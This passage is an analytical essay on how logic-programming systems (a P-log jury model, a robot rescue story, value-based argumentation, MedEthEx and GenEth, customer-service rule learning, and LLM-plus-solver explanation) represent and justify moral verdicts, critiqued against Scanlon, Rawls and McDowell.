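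But Scanlon doubts that anyone can write the exceptions down in full, because any formula would contain phrases such as "sufficiently important", which call for moral judgement. In a hard case, he thinks, people ask what form of a principle no one could reasonably reject. Promising would be pointless if people could break promises whenever they liked, but a principle that made them keep every promise no matter what would be too constraining. Hardship to the person who promised may therefore justify an exception, though less readily if he could have foreseen it. The two hospital rules state a result of such reasoning but not the reasoning itself.

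### Did Ian push him?

A man has died on the side track below a footbridge. Witnesses saw Ian on the bridge, but nobody saw what happened. In *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira present a program that decides whether a jury should find Ian guilty, beyond reasonable doubt, of pushing the man on purpose.

The program uses P-log, which adds probabilities to logic programs. It considers whether Ian was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery, since in either case he might have bumped into the man by accident. Each has a probability of 0.4 before any evidence comes in. In simplified notation, the main rules are:

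```
intentional (0.97) if not hurrying, not slippery.
intentional (0.55) if hurrying, not slippery.
intentional (0.45) if not hurrying, slippery.
intentional (0.05) if hurrying, slippery.
```

guilty if probability(intentional) > 0.95.
not_guilty if probability(intentional) < 0.6.
```

The two verdicts are abducibles, and the program may assume one only if its condition holds. When a piece of evidence is missing, the program averages over the possibilities. If the jury knows that the bridge was slippery but not whether Ian was hurrying, the probability of an intentional push is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.29. The rules give these results for every state of the evidence:

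| | Bridge not slippery | Bridge slippery | Bridge unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian not hurrying | 0.97, guilty | 0.45, not guilty | 0.76, no verdict |
| Ian hurrying | 0.55, not guilty | 0.05, not guilty | 0.35, not guilty |
| Ian's pace unknown | 0.80, no verdict | 0.29, not guilty | 0.597, not guilty |

(Han and colleagues print 0.79 instead of 0.80, which a later chapter corrects.)

Imagine a trial in which the jury first hears that the bridge was dry. The probability is 0.80, and the program returns no verdict. Then a video shows Ian strolling across the bridge, which raises the probability to 0.97:

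```
Ian is guilty, because
    he was not hurrying and the bridge was not slippery,
    this makes it 0.97 probable that he pushed the man on purpose, and
    0.97 is above the agreed standard of 0.95.
```

Finally the defence proves that the bridge was icy after all. The probability falls to 0.45, and the program acquits him.

The contractualist reading appears in later work, such as Saptawijaya and Pereira's *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, which describes the exchange of evidence as argumentation "à la Scanlon". The original paper does not mention Scanlon. On the contractualist reading, the common ground that all sides accept is the standard of 0.95, which Saptawijaya and Pereira take from the legal literature. New evidence may justify an exception to the earlier verdict.

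This conflates two kinds of exception. Ice on the bridge makes it more likely that nobody pushed the man, but it doesn't justify pushing anyone. Scanlon is interested in exceptions that would justify the push, for example if the man was attacking Ian and Ian pushed him in self-defence. The program has no rule for that, so it would convict Ian once the evidence that he pushed the man was strong enough. It determines what Ian did without examining the principle against doing it.

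The standard of proof is a better candidate for contractualist treatment, because a defendant and a future victim of crime have opposing reasons to want it high or low. But the program takes the number as given. The program also departs from what courts do. At 0.80, Han and colleagues conclude that the jury needs more evidence, but a criminal court would normally acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case. With no evidence about Ian's pace or the bridge, the program narrowly acquits. If the initial probabilities had been 0.39 instead of 0.4, the result would have been 0.606, and the program would have reached no verdict.

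Whether any such number can be the standard is controversial. Lewis Ross (2024), in an introduction to the philosophy of legal proof, discusses whether proof is simply a matter of probability and concentrates on the proof paradox. In a familiar version, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one did not. A prosecutor picks one prisoner at random and points out that he is 99% likely to be guilty. A court that applied the 0.95 rule would convict him, but most people think it should not. The prisoner could object that the court has heard nothing about what he himself did. The program has no way to represent an objection to a principle from a person it would affect.

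### The princess changes the rules

In Saptawijaya and Pereira's rescue story the principles themselves change, which they call moral updating. A robot sets out to save a princess from a castle with two guards, a human ninja and a giant spider. To reach her, it must fight one of them. These are the main rules, with some names changed:

```
guard(ninja).    human(ninja).    chance(ninja, 0.7).
guard(spider).                    chance(spider, 0.4).
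survives(G) if chance(G, V), V > 0.6.

save if guard(G), fight(G), survives(G).      (utilitarian rule)
save if guard(G), fight(G).                   (knight rule)

follow_gandhi if guard(G), human(G), not fight(G).
```

"Chance" is the robot's chance of surviving a fight with that guard, and "fight" is an abducible. Both rules for "save" have names, and an update can switch either of them on or off. The last rule belongs to the princess. When she imposes it, the robot has to look for a solution that includes "not fight(ninja)". Saptawijaya and Pereira run the story four times:

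| Rules in force | What the robot does | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| none | stays away | no rule supports saving the princess |
| utilitarian | fights the ninja and saves her | fighting him will save her, and 0.7 is above the threshold of 0.6 |
| utilitarian, Gandhi | gives up | the ninja is human, and 0.4 is too low a chance against the spider |
| utilitarian, Gandhi, knight | fights the spider and dies | she must be saved at any risk, and only the spider is not human |

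The facts about the guards never change, so each new result comes entirely from a new rule. A reader can also see which rule would have to be removed for the robot to survive. Without the princess's ban on killing humans, the robot could have fought the ninja in the last run too.

The rules don't fully capture the principles they are named after. A utilitarian would count everyone's well-being, including the ninja's, but the "utilitarian" rule depends only on whether the robot survives. As printed, the Gandhi rule requires only that there be at least one human guard whom the robot does not fight, so if both guards were human, the robot could kill one of them and still satisfy the rule.

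In an earlier version of the story, written for ACORDA, both guards are human ninjas, and the robot has a 0.4 chance against the stronger one. That program protects each human separately, so the robot cannot follow both the Gandhi rule and the knight rule. The program normally prefers solutions that follow more moral rules. Since no solution follows both, it drops the Gandhi rule in favour of the knight rule, which the princess imposed later, and the robot kills the weaker ninja.

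Saptawijaya and Pereira interpret the story as an argument. The robot defends killing the ninja by its utilitarian rule, the princess answers with an exception, the robot protests that the two rules conflict, and she replies that it must save her whatever the risk. They regard this as a form of deliberative use in Scanlon's sense, and it is deliberative in that the rules determine what the robot may do before it acts. But the princess wins by giving orders. Nobody asks whether a rescuer could reasonably reject a principle that gives him a 60% chance of death to free a prisoner. Scanlon admits that comparing burdens tends to produce very demanding duties, but here the rescuer's burden may well be the heavier one. The ninja has an even stronger complaint, because in the ACORDA version the only reason anyone could give him for his death is that the princess changed her mind.

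### Hal and Carla

Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, but he goes in and takes some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her anything?

The computer scientists Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon took this case from legal philosophy and analyse it using value-based argumentation. In their work, an argument for an act has a standard form: in these circumstances, someone should do this act, because it will bring about new circumstances that achieve a goal and promote a value. Other arguments can attack it, for example on the grounds that the circumstances are not as described or that the act harms another value.

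Whether an attack succeeds depends on the audience, which is a person or group with a ranking of values. On Bench-Capon's definition, an argument defeats the one it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Every reasonable audience ranks facts above all values, since no value can make a false claim true.

The following dispute is a simplified version, not their published analysis:

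| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A. Hal may take the insulin, because he will die without it | life | none |
| B. Taking it violates Carla's property rights | property | A |
| C. Hal will pay for it, which respects her rights | property | B |
| D. Hal has no money | fact | C |

Suppose A and B are the only arguments. An audience that ranks life above property accepts A, because B's attack fails. It also accepts B, which nothing attacks. So it holds that Hal violates Carla's rights but may do so, much as Ross held that a promise still counts when someone rightly breaks it. For an audience that ranks property above life, B defeats A, so Hal may not take the insulin.

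Argument C brings the two audiences together. B and C promote the same value, so C defeats B whatever the ranking. Once B has gone, the audience that puts property first can accept A as well:

```
Hal may take the insulin, because
    he will die without it, and
    although it belongs to Carla, he will pay her for it.
```

The other audience does not need the last line, since it would let Hal take the insulin even if he did not pay. Agreement on the verdict hides a disagreement about the reasons, and argument D exposes it. If Hal has no money, C falls and B returns. These are the results:

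| Arguments on the table | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | permissible | impermissible |
| A, B, C | permissible | permissible |
| A, B, C, D | permissible | impermissible |

Another argument might be that Carla needs the insulin herself and will die if Hal takes it. This argument also promotes life, so it defeats A for both audiences. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat each person's life as a separate value. An audience, perhaps Hal himself, can then rank Hal's life above Carla's, and for that audience Hal may take her last dose.

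### Turning attacks into rules

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed that disputes like this and logic programs are closely related. He ignored what arguments say and kept only a list of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Two rules then determine what to accept. With a third for Bench-Capon's values, they are:

```
accepted(X) if argument(X), not defeated(X).
defeated(X) if defeats(Y, X), accepted(Y).
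defeats(Y, X) if attacks(Y, X), not outranks(X, Y).
```

The predicate "outranks(X, Y)" means that the audience ranks the value of X above the value of Y. When the program includes all four arguments and the audience puts property first, it derives "accepted(d)" because nothing attacks D. D therefore defeats C. With C defeated, no argument defeats B, so the program derives "accepted(b)" and then "defeated(a)". When the audience puts life first, "outranks(a, b)" is true, so the rule for "defeats(b, a)" fails and the program derives "accepted(a)".

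If arguments X and Y attack each other and neither has the higher value, the program has two answer sets, like the program about the librarians Ann and Ben, and the well-founded model leaves both arguments undecided. Dung proved that, in general, the answer sets match what he called stable extensions, which are sets whose members do not attack one another but do attack every argument outside the set. He also proved that the well-founded model matches his grounded extension, which one finds by accepting every argument that has no attackers, discarding the arguments those attack, and repeating with what remains.

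He also did the reverse, turning logic programs into disputes. Here an argument is a conclusion together with the "not" conditions its derivation relies on. Each condition holds only if a particular statement cannot be derived, so another argument can attack the first by deriving that statement. In Ross's accident case, the argument that the man must keep his promise relies on "not overridden". The argument from the victims' danger attacks it by deriving "overridden".

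This gives Saptawijaya and Pereira a good answer to anyone who complains that their programs contain no arguments, since every exception is formally an objection and every program with default negation is a dispute. But the same answer applies to programs that have nothing to do with morality. "The library is open, because it is a weekday and the librarians are not absent" is also an argument in Dung's sense, and a strike would count as an attack on it. A program can therefore contain arguments in this sense and still lack something contractualism requires.

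### Whose objections count?

For Scanlon, the objections to a principle are those of the people who would have to live with it. In the jury program, Ian and the dead man appear only as subjects of the evidence. In the rescue story, the princess introduces rules, but no rule states what burden any of them would place on her, the robot or the ninja.

Value-based argumentation comes closer, since its audiences can be people and it can represent Hal's and Carla's interests separately. But whether an argument succeeds depends on the audience's own ranking of values, which resembles Gaus's theory more than Scanlon's. A property owner who ranks property above life need not reconsider when he learns that Hal will die. Scanlon would ask whether the owner's reason for rejecting Hal's claim is good enough, given what Hal stands to lose.

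The ACORDA version of the rescue story contains an atom called "reasonable", which is true if the robot's chance of survival is above 0.6. A "reasonable rescue" is therefore one that is safe enough for the rescuer, whatever happens to anyone else, so the atom shares only a word with Scanlon's test.

Another program in Han and colleagues' paper shows what can go wrong when nobody looks at the case from each person's point of view. Hank must again decide whether to turn the trolley towards one man, but this time the five may help one another off the track. Each gets help with probability 0.6. Those who get help still die with probability 0.4, and those who don't are certain to die. The program calculates that all five will die with probability 0.107, and multiplies this by five to get about 0.54 deaths. Since this is less than the one death from turning the trolley, its answer is that Hank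 should only watch.

The calculation ignores every outcome in which one, two, three or four people die. Each of the five has a 64% chance of dying, so Hank should expect 3.2 deaths. If he had to justify himself to any one of them, he would have to say, "You will probably die, but it is unlikely that all of you will." Probably no one would accept this as a reason, and a program that had to address each person separately would not have produced it.

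Such a program is possible, at least in outline. The following rules, which do not come from the published papers, express the comparison of burdens that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes:

```
rejectable(P) if alternative(P, Q), burden(P, X, B), not as_heavy(Q, B).
as_heavy(Q, B) if burden(Q, Y, C), C >= B.
```

Someone can reject principle P if it places a burden on her and some alternative Q places no burden as heavy on anyone. For Hal and Carla, the programmer might enter two principles, each the alternative to the other:

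```
burden(never_take, hal, 10).
burden(take_and_replace, carla, 1).
```

The program derives that "never_take" is rejectable, because it costs Hal his life and the alternative costs nobody nearly as much. It does not derive that "take_and_replace" is rejectable:

```
Carla cannot reasonably reject a principle that lets Hal take
and replace her insulin, because
    it places only a small burden on her, and
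    forbidding him to take it would place a far heavier one on Hal.
```

This justification is addressed to a particular person, and it answers her objection by citing someone else's. In these respects it is more contractualist than anything in the jury or rescue programs. However, the programmer still has to supply the numbers, which must reflect every reason a person could have for rejecting a principle, including the disrespect of distributing burdens by race. A programmer who sets Carla's burden at 1 and Hal's at 10 has therefore already made most of the judgment about what is reasonable.

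Saptawijaya and Pereira claim less than this. They speak of capturing "a form of" argumentation and of deliberative use. In their earlier chapter, they still planned to research argumentation and had not yet chosen a formalism for it. They take mainly the structure of principles and exceptions from Scanlon. If the comparison is only about that structure, it holds for the rescue story, where changing a rule changes what the robot may do. It fits the jury less well, because the evidence there concerns only what happened.

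Even a complete contractualist program would leave some cases open. On the ordinary trolley track, one man dies under a principle that lets Hank turn the trolley, and five people die under a principle that forbids it. No single person's burden is heavier than any other's, so under the rules above neither principle can be rejected, although most people think that Hank may save the five. The programmer could add a rule that breaks ties by counting people, but the five would then win by combining their objections, which contractualism was supposed to rule out.

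## Medical decisions: learning the principle that justifies the verdict

A patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and an antibiotic would almost certainly cure it. He refuses the drug because of long-standing religious beliefs. His doctor is not allowed to force it on him, but she can accept his refusal or try again to change his mind.

Ross left conflicts between duties like hers to judgement. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) argue in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, since they can always claim that the duty that suits them is the most important. Their program MedEthEx is meant to supply a procedure for resolving these conflicts. Ethicists give verdicts on a few cases, and the computer, not a person, searches for a principle that yields those verdicts and can be applied to other cases.

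### Scoring a refusal

In MedEthEx, each of the doctor's options gets a score for each of three duties: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for autonomy. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the option will probably lead to severe harm that could have been prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. Beneficence has a similar scale. For autonomy, trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1, accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2.

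A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain or irrational fears. The scores in these four training cases are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy:

| Patient | Try again | Accept | Experts prefer | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
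| Refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| Refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour about its safety | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| Has incurable cancer but is convinced that he is free of it, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | try again | 2, 2, −2 |
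| Refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, because depression has resigned him to life as an outcast | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | try again | 0, 4, −2 |

The learning program uses only the last column. In the religious patient's case, for example, that column shows that the better option does much worse on harm and benefit and better on autonomy. Each case also provides a negative example. If accepting is preferable to trying again, then trying again is not preferable to accepting, so the program reverses the signs and records that 4, 4, −3 must not count as a preference.

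### Searching for a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces logic programs. Given background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples, it searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, yield every positive example and no negative one. In MedEthEx, the rules define "supersedes(A, B)", which means option A is ethically preferable to option B. Each rule sets a lower bound for the difference between A's and B's scores on each duty.

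Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe how such a search can work in a later program. It begins with a rule so general that it covers everything, then raises the bounds until the rule covers no negative example. Applied to the cancer patient's case, the method takes two steps. No difference can be lower than −4, so bounds of −4 exclude nothing:

| Bounds | Negative examples still covered |
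|---|---|
| all three at −4 | all four |
| nonmaleficence at least 1 | 4, 4, −3 |
| nonmaleficence at least 1, autonomy at least −2 | none |

The rule still covers the cancer patient's own case, 2, 2, −2, so the search can stop. It has reached one of the four rules that MedEthEx learned. Without the bounds of −4, the four are:

```
supersedes(A, B) if autonomy >= 3.
supersedes(A, B) if nonmaleficence >= -1, beneficence >= -3,
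                    autonomy >= -1.
supersedes(A, B) if nonmaleficence >= 1, autonomy >= -2.
supersedes(A, B) if beneficence >= 3, autonomy >= -2.
```

In words, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a great improvement in quality of life. Otherwise she should accept it.

With two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit, there are 18 possible cases. The principle tells the doctor to accept all nine fully autonomous refusals. Its verdicts on the other nine are:

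| | No harm if she accepts | Some harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit lost | accept | try again | try again |
| Some benefit lost | accept (virus) | try again (cancer) | try again |
| Great benefit lost | try again (growth) | try again | try again |

Anderson and colleagues emphasise that four training cases were enough to settle the other 14. Twelve of these follow from the training cases on the modest assumption that an option preferable in one case is also preferable in any case where every difference is at least as favourable to it. The other two are the cases in the top row where the doctor should try again. No training case settles them under this assumption, so their verdicts depend on the program's bias towards rules that restrict as few duties as possible.

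No fixed weighting of the duties can reproduce the learned principle, under which a fully autonomous refusal works as a veto. Let n, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The religious patient's case requires 3a > 4n + 4b, and the cancer patient's requires 2n + 2b > 2a, or 4n + 4b > 4a. Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible.

### Justifying the advice on a new case

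Suppose a patient recovering from an operation refuses injections that would probably prevent a painful blood clot. He has heard, wrongly, that they are addictive. The injections would spare him some harm but would not otherwise improve his life. This case, which is not from the published papers, belongs in the middle of the top row, where the verdict depends on the program's bias.

Trying again scores 1, 0, −1 and accepting scores −1, 0, 1, so the differences in favour of trying again are 2, 0, −2. They satisfy the rule that the search found for the cancer patient. In ordinary language, the justification is:

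```
The doctor should try again, because
    accepting the refusal would lead to harm that she could prevent, and
    the refusal is not fully autonomous.
```

These are recognisable normative reasons, and they are better than a printout of the numbers. But the second one translates "autonomy >= −2", and the rule does not contain the false rumour that made the patient's refusal less than fully autonomous. MedEthEx uses the rumour earlier, when its interface asks the user about the case and converts the answers into scores. To explain this to the patient, a program would have to keep those answers and add them to the derivation.

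Anderson and Anderson also suggest supporting a verdict with precedents. A program can trace each rule back to the cases behind it, so the doctor could cite the case of the cancer patient, where the experts thought the doctor should try again to persuade the patient. A critic could then object that the two cases differ in a way that matters, because the cancer patient stood to lose a benefit as well as suffer harm, while the man with the clot would only suffer harm. Nothing in the training cases shows that this difference is irrelevant.

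### Learning which features matter

Later systems applied the same approach to other settings. EthEl, a system for the care of elderly people, learns the same relation "supersedes" to decide whether to remind a patient to take her medication. GenEth, short for "general ethical dilemma analyzer", drops the fixed list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and says which option is better. The program infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature.

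GenEth also detects contradictions, where two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way the scores do not show, so the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. In an example about a car that can take over from its driver, the ethicist begins with three features: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The ethicist then has to add two more, the speed limit and imminent harm to people, to handle a driver who speeds to a hospital with a passenger.

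From six driving cases GenEth learned five rules. Two of them are:

```
supersedes(A, B) if staying_in_lane >= 1.
supersedes(A, B) if preventing_collision >= 1.
```

Each rule is plausible by itself, but they clash in a case that was not among the six training cases. A driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a bale of hay, and the automatic system would keep the car in its lane and hit the bale. Taking control is preferable under the rule about lanes, but leaving the driver in control is preferable under the rule about collisions. The program therefore derives that each option is better than the other and can justify both verdicts. GenEth checks that its rules agree with the training cases, but the rules can still conflict with one another in other cases. Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine the principle, and entering this one would force the program to narrow the rule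 about lanes.

An "Ethical Turing Test" compared GenEth's principles with the judgments of five ethicists, who answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the principles in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with them on each question.

The result is weaker than it looks. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, whose verdicts the program had to reproduce. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and agreed with the program on every question. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The ethicists chose between actions without assessing the program's reasons, so the test measures only whether its verdicts are acceptable.

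Refusal of treatment was the most contested of the four subjects. Anderson and colleagues had chosen medicine in 2006 partly because medical ethicists agree more than ethicists in other applied fields do. In 2014, Anderson and Anderson remarked that autonomous systems were less likely to work on such a sensitive question anyway.

### Rules for customer service

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, doubt that anyone can measure the importance of duties on a scale from −2 to 2. (They also describe MedEthEx as picking the option with the highest weighted sum, but the cases of the religious patient and the cancer patient rule this out.) They learn answer set rules from facts about a situation to check whether customer service staff, and eventually chatbots, comply with a company's code of ethics. Such codes demand honesty and confidentiality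 but seldom explain what these require in a particular conversation.

In their main example, an employee praises a product as environmentally friendly when this is irrelevant to the customer's request. A trainer labels the answer unethical. The learning program, XHAIL, takes this verdict as the head of a rule and collects the facts that could go in its body:

```
unethical(environmentally_friendly) if
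    sensitive_slogan(environmentally_friendly),
    not_relevant(environmentally_friendly).
```

It then generalises by replacing the particular answer with a variable and deleting any conditions it does not need:

```
unethical(X) if answer(X), sensitive_slogan(X), not_relevant(X).
```

XHAIL learned this rule from three unethical answers and two acceptable ones in under two seconds. All three unethical answers used a sensitive slogan that was irrelevant, and the acceptable answers had neither feature, so either condition alone would have separated the examples. Although XHAIL is meant to prefer shorter rules, the published rule keeps both conditions. The choice matters morally because a customer who asks for an environmentally friendly product ought to be told that this one is, and a rule that mentioned only the slogan would classify that answer as unethical. The examples alone cannot establish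 which feature makes an answer unethical and which merely accompanies it.

XHAIL has to start again from all the examples whenever a new one arrives, and it slows down badly as they accumulate. Dyoub and colleagues therefore turned to ILED, which revises its current rule one case at a time. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020), in *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, show how it learns about claims that a product is a healthy way to lose weight or remove hair:

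| Case | Health claim? | Verified certificate? | Trainer's verdict | Answers the rule now counts as unethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | unethical | all |
| 2 | yes | no | unethical | all |
| 3 | no | yes | not unethical | those without a certificate |
| 4 | yes | yes | not unethical | those without a certificate |
| 5 | no | no | not unethical | those that make a claim without a certificate |

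When a chatbot then recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight, the system displays a justification along these lines:

```
This answer is unethical, because
    it claims that the product is a healthy way to lose weight, and
    there is no verified certificate for the claim.
```

This explains more to a customer than an honesty score would. But after the fourth case, the system could also have condemned a chatbot for telling a customer the price of a product without a certificate, with an equally clear justification. The fifth case corrected this mistake.

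The trainer also chooses the words the program uses to describe a case. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019), the atom "exploitEmotions" could apply both to an ordinary emotional appeal and to deliberate manipulation by fear. One training answer that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief is labelled "not unethical". After that case, the rule for emotional advertising classifies an answer as unethical only if it spreads a false belief, although the accompanying text describes manipulating customers through fear or sadness as unethical. The program could not learn that such manipulation is unethical because it had no separate word for it.

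These experiments use small, hand-made sets of examples, and both 2019 papers leave testing in real conversations to future work. The experiments show that ILP can find readable rules that fit a trainer's verdicts, but they don't measure how often such rules would be right about real customers.

### What supports a learned principle

The programmer wrote the moral premises in the programs for the trolley cases. In MedEthEx, the programmer can cite the experts' verdicts as the source of a moral premise, though a critic may still ask what supports those verdicts.

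In one case from Dyoub and colleagues, a customer mentions a competitor's cheaper product, and the employee replies, truthfully, that the competitor uses substandard materials. The trainer labels this reply unethical because employees should not speak badly of competitors, and XHAIL learns a rule against it. The rule may be sensible for a company, but if the product were a child's car seat, most parents would want to be told. The program learns company etiquette and morality in the same way, and labels violations of either "unethical".

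Anderson and Anderson rely on a consensus of ethicists instead of a company's trainer. This is better evidence if the ethicists have good reasons for agreeing, but the program does not contain those reasons. Anderson and colleagues' reason for letting the religious patient refuse is that the decision concerns his own body, and a patient should control what is done to it. The learned rule contains only "autonomy >= 3". If his family ask why the doctor let him die, the rule supports her decision, but the rule is itself based partly on the experts' verdict that she should let him refuse. This argument is circular unless someone adds the reason about his body, which is in the article but not in the program.

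Anderson and colleagues say that their method essentially adopts reflective equilibrium, Rawls's term for the mutual correction of judgements and principles. The comparison is fair in one direction, because their method uses judgements to correct principles. They abstract a principle from cases, test it on others and revise it if it gives a verdict that ethicists reject. The mutual support on which Rawls relies also makes it less objectionable to justify verdicts by a principle learned from verdicts.

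But the learned rules cannot correct the verdicts, because ILP treats the verdicts as data that the rules have to fit. Suppose ethicists of an earlier generation had told doctors to accept a man's refusal of treatment but to keep pressing a woman who refused the same treatment for the same reason. GenEth would detect the contradiction. If the ethicists insisted that both verdicts were correct, it would prompt them for a difference between the cases, and they could enter the patient's sex as a feature. The program would then learn a consistent, readable principle that discriminates by sex. On Rawls's approach, the need for such a feature would be a reason to withdraw one of the verdicts.

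GenEth does let users edit or delete cases, so an ethicist who saw the principle could change her mind and run the program again. This process could be closer to reflective equilibrium. The program would expose the conflict between a verdict and the principle, and she would have to decide which to give up. In *Towards practical ethics for AI*, Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues suggest that moral norms could perhaps emerge from ethical reasoning about particular situations. That depends on whether the reasoning can also overturn the initial verdicts on those situations.

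### Can anyone write the principle down?

John McDowell would object to the whole project. *Virtue and Reason* (1979) argues that a good person's understanding of how to act cannot be reduced to a set of rules, because any code, however carefully written, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. McDowell draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, which holds that even continuing a series of numbers relies on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. He thinks a good person's understanding is closer to perception, a reliable sensitivity to what each situation requires. Dancy's particularism is a related view, but McDowell's objection applies even if there are true moral principles that no finite code can express.

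ILP illustrates Wittgenstein's point clearly, because more than one rule fits the four medical cases. MedEthEx advises the doctor about the man with the blood clot only because it is biased towards short rules. A more cautious program trained on the same cases would have kept a lower bound on beneficence and given no verdict.

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson concede that ethicists may not agree about every kind of action, but they expect agreement in the areas where people are likely to use autonomous machines. They also think it is easier to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. They say machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. A machine then needs only a principle that covers agreed cases in one narrow domain, not a code for all of morality.

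This answer succeeds almost trivially for MedEthEx, because there are only 18 possible cases and a programmer could codify any set of verdicts by listing them all. But the domain is this small only after someone has represented a patient as three pairs of numbers, and that step still needs the sensitivity McDowell describes. The doctor must see that a refusal based on a religious prohibition is fully autonomous while one based on a false rumour is not, even if she thinks both beliefs are mistaken. The criteria help her, but they use the word "sufficiently", and someone has to judge what is sufficient.

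Suppose the man with the infection converted only last month. Under the criteria, a value that will probably change counts as an inner constraint. If his doctor thinks his faith will last, she scores accepting his refusal at +2 for autonomy, and MedEthEx advises her to accept it. If she thinks it may fade, she scores it at +1, and the program advises her to try again. Ethicists might well disagree about his case, and Anderson and Anderson would then want a human to decide. But the program cannot identify the case as disputed, because once she has entered her score, it has the same numbers as a case on which the experts agree.

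## Moral explanations written by a language model and checked by a solver

Suppose someone admits, "I crushed the frog." A program might contain the rule that an act violates a norm of care if it physically harms an animal, but it can't apply that rule without others stating that crushing is harm and that frogs are animals. Those two rules are easy to add, but the program would need more to handle stamping on a toad or running over a hedgehog, and the rule about crushing would wrongly classify "I crushed my exam" as harm. The programs for promises, trolleys and air raids avoid this difficulty because their programmers chose the vocabulary. MedEthEx avoids it by asking a person to score each case.

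Large language models pick up much of this everyday knowledge by learning to continue text from enormous collections of writing. They can explain in fluent English why it is wrong to crush a frog, but the explanation may have gaps or contradict itself. Several research groups therefore have a language model write the facts and rules, then use a solver to check what follows from them.

### From a draft to a proof

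Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) describe a system of this type, Logic-Explainer, in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*. One of their examples is the sentence "I left from the prison without checking out."

A separate tool first labels who acted, what they did and what they did it to. The language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, receives these labels together with six norms (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) and descriptions of what violates them. It generates a draft explanation and selects the norm that the act violates. Here it selected authority and generated two premises, that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out is a procedure that keeps everyone safe.

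The model then translates its premises into rules. In simplified form, the program now looks roughly like this:

```
violates_authority(Act, Place) if disobedience(Act), authority(Place).
authority(Place) if prison(Place).
keeps_safe(Act) if checking_out(Act).
leaves_without_checking_out(act1).
prison(place1).
```

The rule about violating authority is one of the system's fixed definitions. The solver works backwards from each possible violation. To prove a violation of authority, it needs both "authority(place1)" and "disobedience(act1)". The first follows from the fact about the prison, but no rule yields the second, so the search fails.

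Logic-Explainer then prompted the model for the missing premises. The model generated seven, including that leaving a prison without permission is a form of disobedience towards the people who run it. With these, the solver found a proof that reached the norm the model had named, so the system counted the explanation as valid. But the explanation was redundant because the proof did not use every premise. After another round, three premises remained: leaving without permission breaches the prison's rules, it is disobedience, and it challenges the legitimacy of the justice system.

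One of the four discarded premises was that skipping the checkout can create security risks and harm both inmates and the public. The proof does not need this premise because the definition requires only disobedience. But the premise helps explain why a prison's rules deserve obedience, so a premise that is redundant in the proof can still be the best normative reason in the explanation.

An ordinary Prolog system would not have found the proof even then, because "leaves without checking out" and "leaves without permission" are different names. Logic-Explainer's solver, NLProlog, also accepts names with similar meanings. It scores the similarity of two names by how their words occur in large bodies of text, accepts a match above 0.5, and multiplies the scores along the proof. In the frog example, "crush" matches "physical harm" at 0.672. The language model has added that crushing is compression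 and that compression is a pushing force. The proof uses these steps because "pushing force" matches "physical harm" at a higher score, 0.823. The same steps would also prove that someone who pushes a frog out of the path of a car has physically harmed it.

### What the scores measured

Quan and colleagues tested the system on everyday sentences from ETHICS, a public collection of moral judgements, after three annotators had labelled the norms that each act violated. They used 166 easier and 145 harder sentences. For comparison, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to explain the same sentences by chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out steps before its answer. These are the results in per cent:

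| | Valid, easier | Valid, harder | Valid but redundant, easier | Valid but redundant, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22.9 | 10.3 | 65.8 | 66.7 |
| Logic-Explainer, first draft | 40.4 | 31.7 | 86.6 | 78.3 |
| Logic-Explainer, after three revisions | 65.1 | 55.2 | 4.6 | 6.2 |

The last two columns give shares of the valid explanations only. The drop in redundancy looks largest when measured against Logic-Explainer's first drafts, which were more redundant than the chains of thought. Most of the improvement came early, and the third revision raised validity by only about three percentage points.

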